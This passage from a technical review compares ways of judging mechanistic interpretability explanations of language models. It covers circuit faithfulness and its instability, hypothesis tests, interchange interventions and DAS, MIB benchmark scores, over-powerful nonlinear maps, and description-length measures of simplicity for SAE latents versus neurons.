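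The circuit found also depends on the data used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied edge attribution patching, a family of methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, which is much faster than ablating the edges one by one. They searched for a circuit using each of 100 random resamples of each dataset. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56, and the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs.

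Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using a task in which the model must name a year later than a given one. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of inputs, and the seventh, found with a different kind of mean ablation, disagreed on 41%. Two of the six had 10 and 28 edges and an overlap of 0.086, which works out at three shared edges, so very different circuits can have nearly equal scores. On the other two tasks, however, every circuit disagreed with this model on at least 69% of inputs, so some of the instability comes from circuits that are too inaccurate to accept.

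A better search method removes part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues changed how the gradients are weighted, the circuits they found on resampled data overlapped at least as much as before. Rewording the prompts was a harder problem. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing singular or plural verbs fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because there is no limit to the ways of phrasing it. Méloux and colleagues had found a much less worrying average overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets.

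The prompts used for scoring also affect the score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for circuits found on four variants of the indirect-object task in GPT-2. All four were more faithful on sentences that name the subject first (BABA) than on sentences that name the indirect object first (ABBA). Even the circuit found on ABBA sentences scored −0.12 on those and 0.20 on BABA sentences. Miller and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the hand-built circuit, so the difference seems to come more from the sentences than from any one explanation.

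### Statistical tests as a common standard

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to supply this with tests that have a fixed threshold for passing. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. Shi and colleagues allowed any probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
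- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it. The threshold was 90% of such added edges.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

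| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit outscores the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass | none (identical scores) |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail | 7% |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass | 10% |

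Shi and colleagues report in their appendix that fewer than half of the edges in the Python circuit were significant. They could remove about half of the edges from the later-year circuit, and a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

A more lenient test compares a circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. This is good evidence that the researchers had found something real, even though both circuits failed all three ideal tests.

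A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a difference, which is more likely with little data. If a circuit outscores the model on 2 prompts out of 10, the equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.18 and the circuit passes. With 20 out of 100, it clearly fails. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails, while one that is far better on half the prompts and far worse on the rest passes.

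The tests' results still depend on the method of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing the entire model did less damage on two tasks than removing only the circuit. This anomaly disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

Comparison with random circuits seems the most appealing common standard because a researcher can draw random sets of neurons as easily as random sets of latents, but it ranks each explanation only against sets of the same unit. If most random sets of latents are useless and most random sets of neurons work moderately well, beating 90% of the sets of latents is a smaller achievement than beating 90% of the sets of neurons.

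### When a score can decide between explanations

A low score can be enough to reject an explanation. If someone claims that certain edges are sufficient for a behaviour, and the behaviour disappears when only those edges are intact, the claim is false. But the test must match the claim. Miller and colleagues recommend using edge ablation to test a circuit defined by edges, and testing a circuit at particular token positions if it is defined at those positions. A researcher who set out to explain only how the model chooses between two names can reasonably dismiss a poor result under zero ablation.

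A high score is only limited evidence for an explanation. According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit can show that the chosen intervention changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

A researcher can rank two explanations by their scores only if both use the same target, inputs and ablation. Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with latents comes close to meeting these conditions, but it is hard to apply the same ablation to different units. Most latents are zero on most inputs, so setting one to zero puts it in an ordinary state, but an attention head may never output zero in normal use, and later layers may depend on its average output.

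Latents also leave part of the activations unexplained, the reconstruction error x − x̂. Adding this error back during the test credits the latents with information they do not capture. Leaving it out puts a circuit of latents at a disadvantage to a circuit of neurons, which has no such error. Either policy is defensible, but if the ranking reverses when the policy changes, it gives no reason to prefer one unit to the other.

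## Accuracy as surviving interventions

Ablation can show that a network depends on a part, but not what the part computes. An explanation that names an intermediate quantity, such as nesting depth, makes a more specific prediction, because changing that quantity should change the output in a predictable way. Causal abstraction, the framework behind the causal-variable methods, tests such predictions by swapping parts of the network's internal state between two inputs and comparing the result with what a proposed algorithm predicts. This is a promising common test for methods that use different units, because the parts can be neurons, latents or anything else in that state.

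### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to explain what it means for a physical system to implement a computation. They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models correspond if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

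τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Changing the network and translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same state as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive* abstraction locates them by assigning each one its own set of network variables, with no overlap between sets.

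Consider an invented network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm first computes an intermediate total, S = a + b, and then adds c. The network has a layer of two neurons:

h₁ = S + 2c,  h₂ = 2S − c,  output = (3h₁ + h₂)/5

For the base input 2 + 3 + 4, S is 5, the activations are (13, 6) and the output is 9. For the source input 6 + 2 + 3, S is 8, the activations are (14, 13) and the output is 11. If S comes from the source and everything else from the base, the algorithm gives 8 + 4 = 12.

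Copying only the first neuron's activation from the source gives (14, 6) and an output of 9.6. Copying only the second gives 10.4, and copying both just gives the source's answer, 11. No set of neurons holds S, but the direction r = (1, 2)/√5 does. Copying only the part of the activations that lies along r gives

h′ = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) r = (13, 6) + (3, 6) = (16, 12)

and the output is (48 + 12)/5 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

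IIA = pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs tested

This test can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs. A rival algorithm might compute T = b + c first and then add a. It gives the right answer for every input, so comparing ordinary outputs cannot rule it out. But the layer has the same activations for 2 + 3 + 4 and 3 + 2 + 4, although T is 7 for the first and 6 for the second. The layer therefore does not contain T, and no way of swapping its activations can match the rival algorithm's predictions for every pair of inputs.

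The choice of input pairs also affects the score. If S is the same in both inputs, the algorithm predicts no change, so an alignment can pass even if the swap never affects the network's output. A fair test needs many pairs for which the swap should change the answer.

### Learning where a variable is

In a real network, the researcher does not know the direction in advance. Atticus Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy. DAS then begins with a random rotation of the activation space and repeats these steps:

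1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors.
2. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation to raise the probability of the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The network's own weights do not change. In the three-digit example, training should turn the first axis until it lines up with r. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that were not used to train DAS.

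### Scores on a common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses these tools in two tracks. Its tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check whether circuit methods find the right edges.

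The circuit track measures how far a method's circuits are from perfect faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. On the indirect-object task in Llama, a version of edge attribution patching scored 0.01, its counterpart for nodes scored 0.19, and random circuits scored 0.74. Part of the gap between edges and nodes arises because the benchmark counts each node as all of its outgoing edges when measuring circuit size, so circuits made of nodes cannot be as small.

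The causal variable track is more directly relevant to the choice of units. Researchers propose an algorithm for a task, and each method has to locate one of the algorithm's variables in the network. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. For example, the right answer to the base question might be D, while the source question has differently lettered choices and its right answer is in second place. Copying the position from the source question should make the network answer B, the letter of the base question's second choice, whereas copying the answer letter should make it give the source question's letter, so the test can distinguish the two variables. This track also includes questions about the country, continent and language of cities, from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL.

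Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of dividing up an activation vector. Three use units that exist before the test: the vector's individual entries, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and latents from published SAEs. For these three, the researchers trained a mask to select which units to swap. The fourth method, DAS, learns its own subspace, and the fifth swaps the entire vector. The table shows the IIA for four variables in Llama, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

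| Unit | Answer position, ARC (easy questions) | Answer position, colour questions | Carried digit in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected entries | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Selected SAE latents | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
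| Entire vector | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS did best in every column, and the SAE latents did worse than individual entries of the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues call these entries "neurons", but the neurons that Arora and colleagues compared with latents were MLP neurons. The two studies therefore support different claims, though neither found a clear advantage for latents.

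IIA does not penalise an explanation for using too much of the network. When the variable was the answer letter, swapping the entire vector scored 100% at Llama's best layer on both kinds of multiple-choice question. This shows that the vector determines the answer, but swapping all of it does not divide it into parts. Tests that require a method to separate two variables, such as position and letter, are more informative.

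The carried digit in addition shows how hard it is to interpret a low score. The ones digits produce a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so copying the carry from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama's answer changed this way only some of the time, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry, or that they may represent it in a way that no linear method can find, in which case the proposed algorithm is right but has been matched to the wrong units in the network.

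### Whether the contest is fair

DAS has two advantages over the other methods. It learns its units from the proposed algorithm, using the same kind of swaps that the benchmark later scores. It also has more freedom, since a subspace can have any orientation. A selection of k entries is a k-dimensional subspace, so DAS could in principle find it. When selected entries beat DAS, as they did for the answer letter at Gemma's best layer on ARC (99% to 94%), the cause is probably the training or the choice of k rather than entries being better units.

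Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the first advantage and treat DAS as a skyline, a level for unsupervised methods to aim at. This is a sensible use of DAS's scores, but the scores don't show that learned subspaces are better units than latents, because an SAE learns its latents without any information about the task.

The comparison between entries, principal components and latents is much fairer because all three kinds of unit exist before the researcher proposes an algorithm, and their masks get the same supervision. The result is evidence against using the published SAEs to locate variables that someone has already named. It provides little evidence about whether researchers can use latents to find variables that nobody had thought of. DAS cannot find such variables because it needs an algorithm to begin with.

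### When the map is too powerful

A rotation is only one kind of map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any function that is reversible within each layer. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

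- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable a place and leave at least one neuron per layer unused.
- The network solves the task.

The match covers only swaps whose values come from real inputs, which are the swaps that researchers usually make.

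In the proof, the map itself computes what the algorithm computes. Each input produces different activations, so the input can be recovered from them, and the map can use it to calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, because such activations always exist. The map may be as irregular as a lookup table, and the network need not calculate the variable anywhere.

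This result does not apply to the two-neuron layer, which breaks the second assumption because it produces the same activations for 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models rarely lose information in this way. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs. The third assumption is less secure, since some architectures may have outputs that no activations can produce, but this seems rare in practice.

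The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues ran experiments to test whether one can be learned. They trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors and report whether both pairs match or both differ. When the map was a rotation, IIA for an algorithm that checks each pair separately dropped sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and others had found earlier. With a more complex map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be located depended on the map. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even in a network with random weights.

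The next experiment used the indirect-object task in Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm being tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Only the two largest models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet complex maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. A random network has no method for finding an indirect object, so the map must have learned the task from its training examples.

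Matching failed for an algorithm that copies the first of the four vectors and does the rest in one step. IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the activations seem to contain the vector. In practice, then, researchers can match many wrong algorithms to a network, but not necessarily all.

### Possible safeguards

One safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed to generalise and IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to address the question of which maps to allow. MIB includes such a check for the indirect-object task, where the private test set uses names that do not appear in the public data.

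In a stricter example, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* approximates activations with a formula that combines a vector for each word with a vector for the word's position in a structure. After training on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, the formula also worked on sentences in which it was, which a lookup table of training sentences would not do. But working on new inputs doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either, because the maps in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments also worked on held-out examples.

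Another safeguard is to run the same test on an untrained network. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a rotation's score rose with the model's accuracy. This makes the rotation seem more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. However, the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

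A third possibility is to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers proposed several remedies but never settled the debate.

### Linear maps can also mislead

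The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but false matches can still occur. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes how a map can join a direction that distinguishes inputs with one that affects the output, even though the two are unrelated in the network.

Their thought experiment adds a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject to a language model, without connecting it to anything later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". A separate direction controls the verb and is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" is then (−3, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" is (3, −1). Replacing the first phrase's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the second phrase's moves the first phrase to (0, 2). The second number is now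 positive, so the model continues with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

Ordinary sentences would expose this mistake, because the model does not normally write "the woman are". The three-digit network is a harder case if it has a third neuron that records b and has no effect on the output. An invertible linear map can then describe the layer by the coordinates a, b and T = b + c. Copying T from 6 + 2 + 3 to 2 + 3 + 4 gives 2 + 5 = 7, as the rival algorithm predicts, and the prediction holds for every other pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% even though the network never adds b and c first.

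These are constructed examples, but the follow-up reports that DAS also finds parasite features in language models trained in the usual way, when tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps in those experiments were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. Makelov and others showed in 2024 that swapping a subspace could change the output through an otherwise inactive pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that an intervention can be valid even if it uses directions that normally have no effect. That reply seems reasonable if the aim is to control the model, but it is less convincing if the aim is to explain what the model does when nobody intervenes.

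### A limit on the map is an assumption about units

The test needs some limit on the map, and each limit assumes something about the units. Allowing the map only to select neurons assumes that each variable has its own neurons, while allowing it to rotate the activations assumes that variables occupy linear subspaces. Allowing nonlinear maps lets the test find nonlinear variables, but it also admits more false matches. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, using linear maps if they have reason to think the variables are linear. That reason has to come from outside the test, because a test limited to linear maps cannot find nonlinear variables.

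Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of equivalence classes, which are groups of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Interventions can rule out some groups, but choosing within a group requires further assumptions, which researchers should state. In the three-neuron example, a researcher who allows only selections of neurons finds neither a + b nor b + c. One who allows rotations finds a + b and rejects b + c, while one who allows any invertible linear map accepts both. All three can use the same input pairs and IIA formula. The measure is uniform once they agree on a class of maps, but it still depends on their judgment, because the choice of class can decide which units pass.

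## Simplicity and the problem of what to count

A researcher can usually raise an accuracy score by adding units to an explanation or allowing a more flexible map, so a high score means more when the explanation is also simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that their three measures of simplicity (number of entities, description length and shortest program) may rank explanations differently, and this happens even in a tiny example.

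### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), making nine combinations. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Suppose both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

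Which dictionary is simpler depends on what is counted. The first has fewer latents, six against nine, but the second has fewer active on any input, so its L0 is 1 instead of 2. SAE training penalises activity but not dictionary size, which pushes large SAEs towards combined latents even when these add no new information. Leask and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small, where replacing latents in one SAE with the matching latents from a larger one lowered L0 on average.

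Description length is the number of bits needed to tell a receiver which latents are active. If the nine combinations are equally common, the nine-latent dictionary needs log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per input. With six latents there are 15 possible pairs, and naming one takes log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits. The receiver also needs the dictionary. If each latent takes 80 bits to describe, the dictionary takes 480 bits for six latents and 720 for nine. The nine-latent dictionary therefore takes 240 more bits to send but saves 0.74 bits per input, so its total description length is shorter only after about 326 inputs.

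Six of the 15 pairs never occur, because they combine two colours or two shapes. A code designed for inputs with exactly one colour and one shape needs only log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits per input, the same as for nine latents. With this code, the six-latent account stays shorter however much data there is. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of code even when the latents are the same, and under the first code it also depends on the amount of data.

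The two dictionaries score almost the same on the third measure. If the direction for "blue square" is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square", a program can store six directions and compute the other nine by addition. The larger dictionary then needs only a few extra instructions.

### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length as a replacement for L0 in choosing between SAEs. They call the result an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle, which recommends the model that gives the shortest description of the data. The sender transmits the latents for each input, and the receiver uses the SAE's decoder to rebuild the activations. The decoder has to be sent only once, so they neglect its cost when there is a lot of data. A rough upper limit on the remaining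 cost, in bits per input, is

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits used to state how strongly an active latent responds.

For a published GPT-2 small SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, taking B as 7 gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary at the other extreme, with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, has an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its description length at 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied 7 by log₂ D, which is 1,999 here, instead of adding the two to get 2,006. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one that loses information, since it explains 93% of the variance in the activations.

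Ignoring the decoder's size is reasonable for an SAE that describes billions of tokens. At 8 bits per number, a decoder with 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each takes about 154 million bits, as many as the latents for 109,000 tokens. An explanation of one behaviour on a few hundred prompts covers far less text, so the decoder would make up most of its length.

To choose the width of a dictionary, Ayonrinde and colleagues follow these steps:

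1. Set the largest acceptable error, either in the reconstruction or in the model's loss.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and levels of sparsity that stay within it.
3. Round the latents' activations as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs to state its value, and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

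An experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, compared SAEs by description length, using about 5 bits for each active latent. In narrow SAEs with a high L0, the latents were small fragments of digits, and most of the bits encoded their many values. In very wide SAEs with a low L0, the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset, and specifying which ones were active took more bits. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents were longer strokes shared by several digits. Choosing by L0 alone would have favored the SAEs whose latents looked like whole digits.

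The strokes do seem the most sensible parts of a digit, but the researchers judged this themselves on one small set of images and did not collect ratings from other people. Their GPT-2 figures describe an existing SAE, and they did not search for the best width in a language model. Such a search would take a lot of compute, since the method requires training many SAEs to keep one.

### When a combined latent saves bits

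Ayonrinde and colleagues also use entropy to decide when an SAE should give a combination its own latent. A latent that is simply on with probability p, and off otherwise, has entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. Encoding them with one latent each takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.94 bits per input. We could instead use three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. If A and B are independent, the three latents need slightly more, 0.95 bits. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, they need only 0.69 bits. L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so it cannot show whether the combined latent saves bits.

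This is a better rule than L0, but it does not guarantee that the colour and shape latents are kept. The entropy calculation assumes that the latents are independent, so it includes extra bits to allow for a shape with two colours. The six-latent dictionary wastes more bits this way. The table compares four codes, again counting 80 bits per latent for the dictionary.

| How the code states what is active | Bits per input, six latents | Bits per input, nine latents | Inputs needed before nine are shorter |
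|---|---|---|---|
| Names each active latent separately, as in L0 × log₂ D | 5.17 | 3.17 | 121 |
| States whether each latent is on, using its entropy | 5.51 | 4.53 | 245 |
| Names the whole active set at once | 3.91 | 3.17 | 326 |
| Names one colour and one shape | 3.17 | 3.17 | never |

If we leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, the nine latents under their own code give the shortest description from the first input onward.

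They suggest that SAEs could use fewer bits by arranging latents in a hierarchy. Suppose 40% of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and another for other animals, which takes 2 × H(0.2) = 1.44 bits to encode. In a hierarchy, the sender first says whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes H(0.4) + 0.4 × H(0.5) = 1.37 bits, although L0 rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But the ordinary SAE would also need only 1.37 bits if its code took into account that the two latents are never active together. The reduction comes from using a known regularity in the data, which a researcher could build into the code for either set of latents.

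### Putting errors on the same scale

MDL-SAEs are compared at a fixed level of error. A fuller use of the principle also counts the corrections that the receiver needs to recover the data exactly:

total = bits for the dictionary + bits for the latents + bits for the errors

As with the hard-to-vary formula, an extra latent is then worth having if it saves more bits in corrections than it costs. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in all n dimensions, and the sender always rounds them to the same precision, reducing the mean squared error from e₁ to e₂ saves

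(n/2) log₂(e₁/e₂)

bits per input. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a 10% reduction saves 58 bits. With the GPT-2 figures above, each additional active latent costs 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits. The reduction is therefore worth two more active latents per token, but not three. This removes the need for a separate weight such as λ in SAE training.

The researcher still has to decide what the message should convey. The calculation above counts the bits needed to encode every error in the activations, including errors that don't affect later layers. Someone who wants to explain only the model's predictions could count the rise in loss instead. A rise of 0.3 nats, as in the earlier example of loss recovered, is 0.43 bits per token, so even removing it completely would save fewer bits than one more active latent would add. The two codes assign very different numbers of bits to errors because one is meant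 to explain the activations and the other only the predictions. Measuring both in bits does not settle which one to use.

The count also depends on what the receiver already has. A receiver that has the network's weights needs no further description of the neurons, but still needs the directions of an SAE's latents.

### How many neurons make a circuit

Arora and colleagues at Transluce measured simplicity by the number of nodes in a circuit when they compared neurons with latents on verb agreement. A node is one unit at one token position. They used four templates, one of which produces sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They varied the number of nodes kept to see how many a good circuit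 needs.

Measuring neurons inside the MLP instead of at its output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors representations that align with individual neurons.

The ranking method also mattered. Under integrated gradients, a common method that averages a node's gradient over several steps between two activation values, circuits of neurons still needed somewhat more nodes than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the given input. The rest can then be treated as linear, apart from a correction where two signals multiply, and a single gradient calculation scores every node. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons roughly matched those built from SAEs trained on the MLP's output. The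 number of nodes in a circuit is therefore only an upper limit on the number needed, since a better search may find a smaller circuit.

In similar tests on two Gemma 2 models, neurons also came close to latents. In the smaller model, widening the SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents had little effect on circuit size.

Node counts leave out attention heads and connections. The count of 200 excludes attention heads because they stay active while the MLP neurons are ablated. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Circuits made of latents could also include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single node, although it is a vector of unexplained activity. Counting it as one node makes these circuits look smaller than they are, which strengthens the case for neurons.

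Description length would separate neurons from SAE latents more sharply than the node count does, if it included the dictionary. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and SAEs of the width used here have about a million latents across its layers. Naming one neuron takes 18.8 bits and naming one latent takes 20, so naming 200 of either takes nearly the same number of bits. But each latent's direction is a list of 4,096 numbers. At 8 bits per number, 200 directions add about 6.6 million bits, while the neurons add nothing for a receiver who has the network. A supporter of SAEs could fairly reply that one dictionary serves thousands of circuits, so no single circuit's description length should include the whole dictionary.

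Shabalin and Piotrowski, who compared neurons with transcoders, support part of this result and qualify the rest. They keep only the most active neurons in each layer, around 50 per token, and count each neuron as two units because its positive and negative activations respond to different inputs. In Gemma 3 4B, these neurons alone reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than always predicting its mean would. A learned square matrix for the layer helps the neurons preserve the model's predictions, but L0 does not count the matrix's entries.

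They also built attribution graphs, which show how units influence one another and the output on one prompt. On 30 prompts, they compared neurons and transcoders by a score that reflects how much of the influence runs through the units instead of through error terms. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token. TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active, did not score higher than neurons. Neurons can therefore match some learned dictionaries on sparsity but do worse than others, and a result for one dictionary does not necessarily apply to latents in general.

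### Simplicity for a human reader

A short description can be useless to a person. Once the receiver has GPT-2's weights, the sender can transmit the text at no more than log₂ 50,257 = 15.6 bits per token, and the receiver can run the network to compute every activation exactly. This is about a ninetieth of the SAE's 1,405 bits, but a person learns nothing from it about how the network works.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each latent separately, and the explanation of several latents together should be the sum of the separate explanations. 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs, far too many to study one by one. An ordinary SAE meets the condition because its decoder adds up the directions of the active latents.

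The condition is weaker than it seems, because the entries of a vector always add up to the vector, whether or not any entry means something by itself. In their GPT-2 comparison, Ayonrinde and colleagues say that the raw activations satisfy the condition too, although elsewhere they describe such activations as too entangled to interpret. Readers also need parts they can recognise, and description length does not measure whether they can recognise them.

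Which labels a reader finds simpler also depends on the task. For someone looking at a single input, one label, "blue square", is at least as easy as two, "blue" and "square", but for someone learning the whole dictionary, six separate labels are easier than nine combined ones. The gap grows quickly. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes require 30 separate latents or 1,000 combined ones. Kuhn describes astronomers having the same difficulty when they compared Copernicus's system with Ptolemy's.

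Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched the groups that other researchers had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The diagram of six groups is easy to follow, but it leaves out 234 neurons, and its simplicity comes more from the grouping than from the choice of neurons or latents.

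In other cases, a learned unit does make the explanation easier to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In one layer, the word activates three neurons that also respond to unrelated things, whereas a transcoder has latents specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons. They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, but this almost never happened with neurons. For a receiver who has the network, naming three neurons is shorter than describing a new direction, but most people would find a single unit for "red" simpler. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the network represents such concepts as units, so the latents, though easier to read, may not describe it more accurately than the neurons do.

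## Accuracy and simplicity measured together by proofs

A compact proof tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together by measuring how much the explanation helps someone prove that a network works. Researchers have applied such proofs to the dispute that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, in which two teams gave incompatible explanations of the same kind of network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained it in terms of matrices, while *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used sets called cosets.

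The networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a row of objects such as cards. Given two permutations a and b, the network must output the single permutation ab that has the same effect as b followed by a. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication and call the permutations of n objects, together with the operation, the group Sₙ. Both teams studied S₅, which has 120 permutations and so 14,400 pairs. S₃, with only six permutations, is enough to show how the explanations differ.

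### Two explanations of one network

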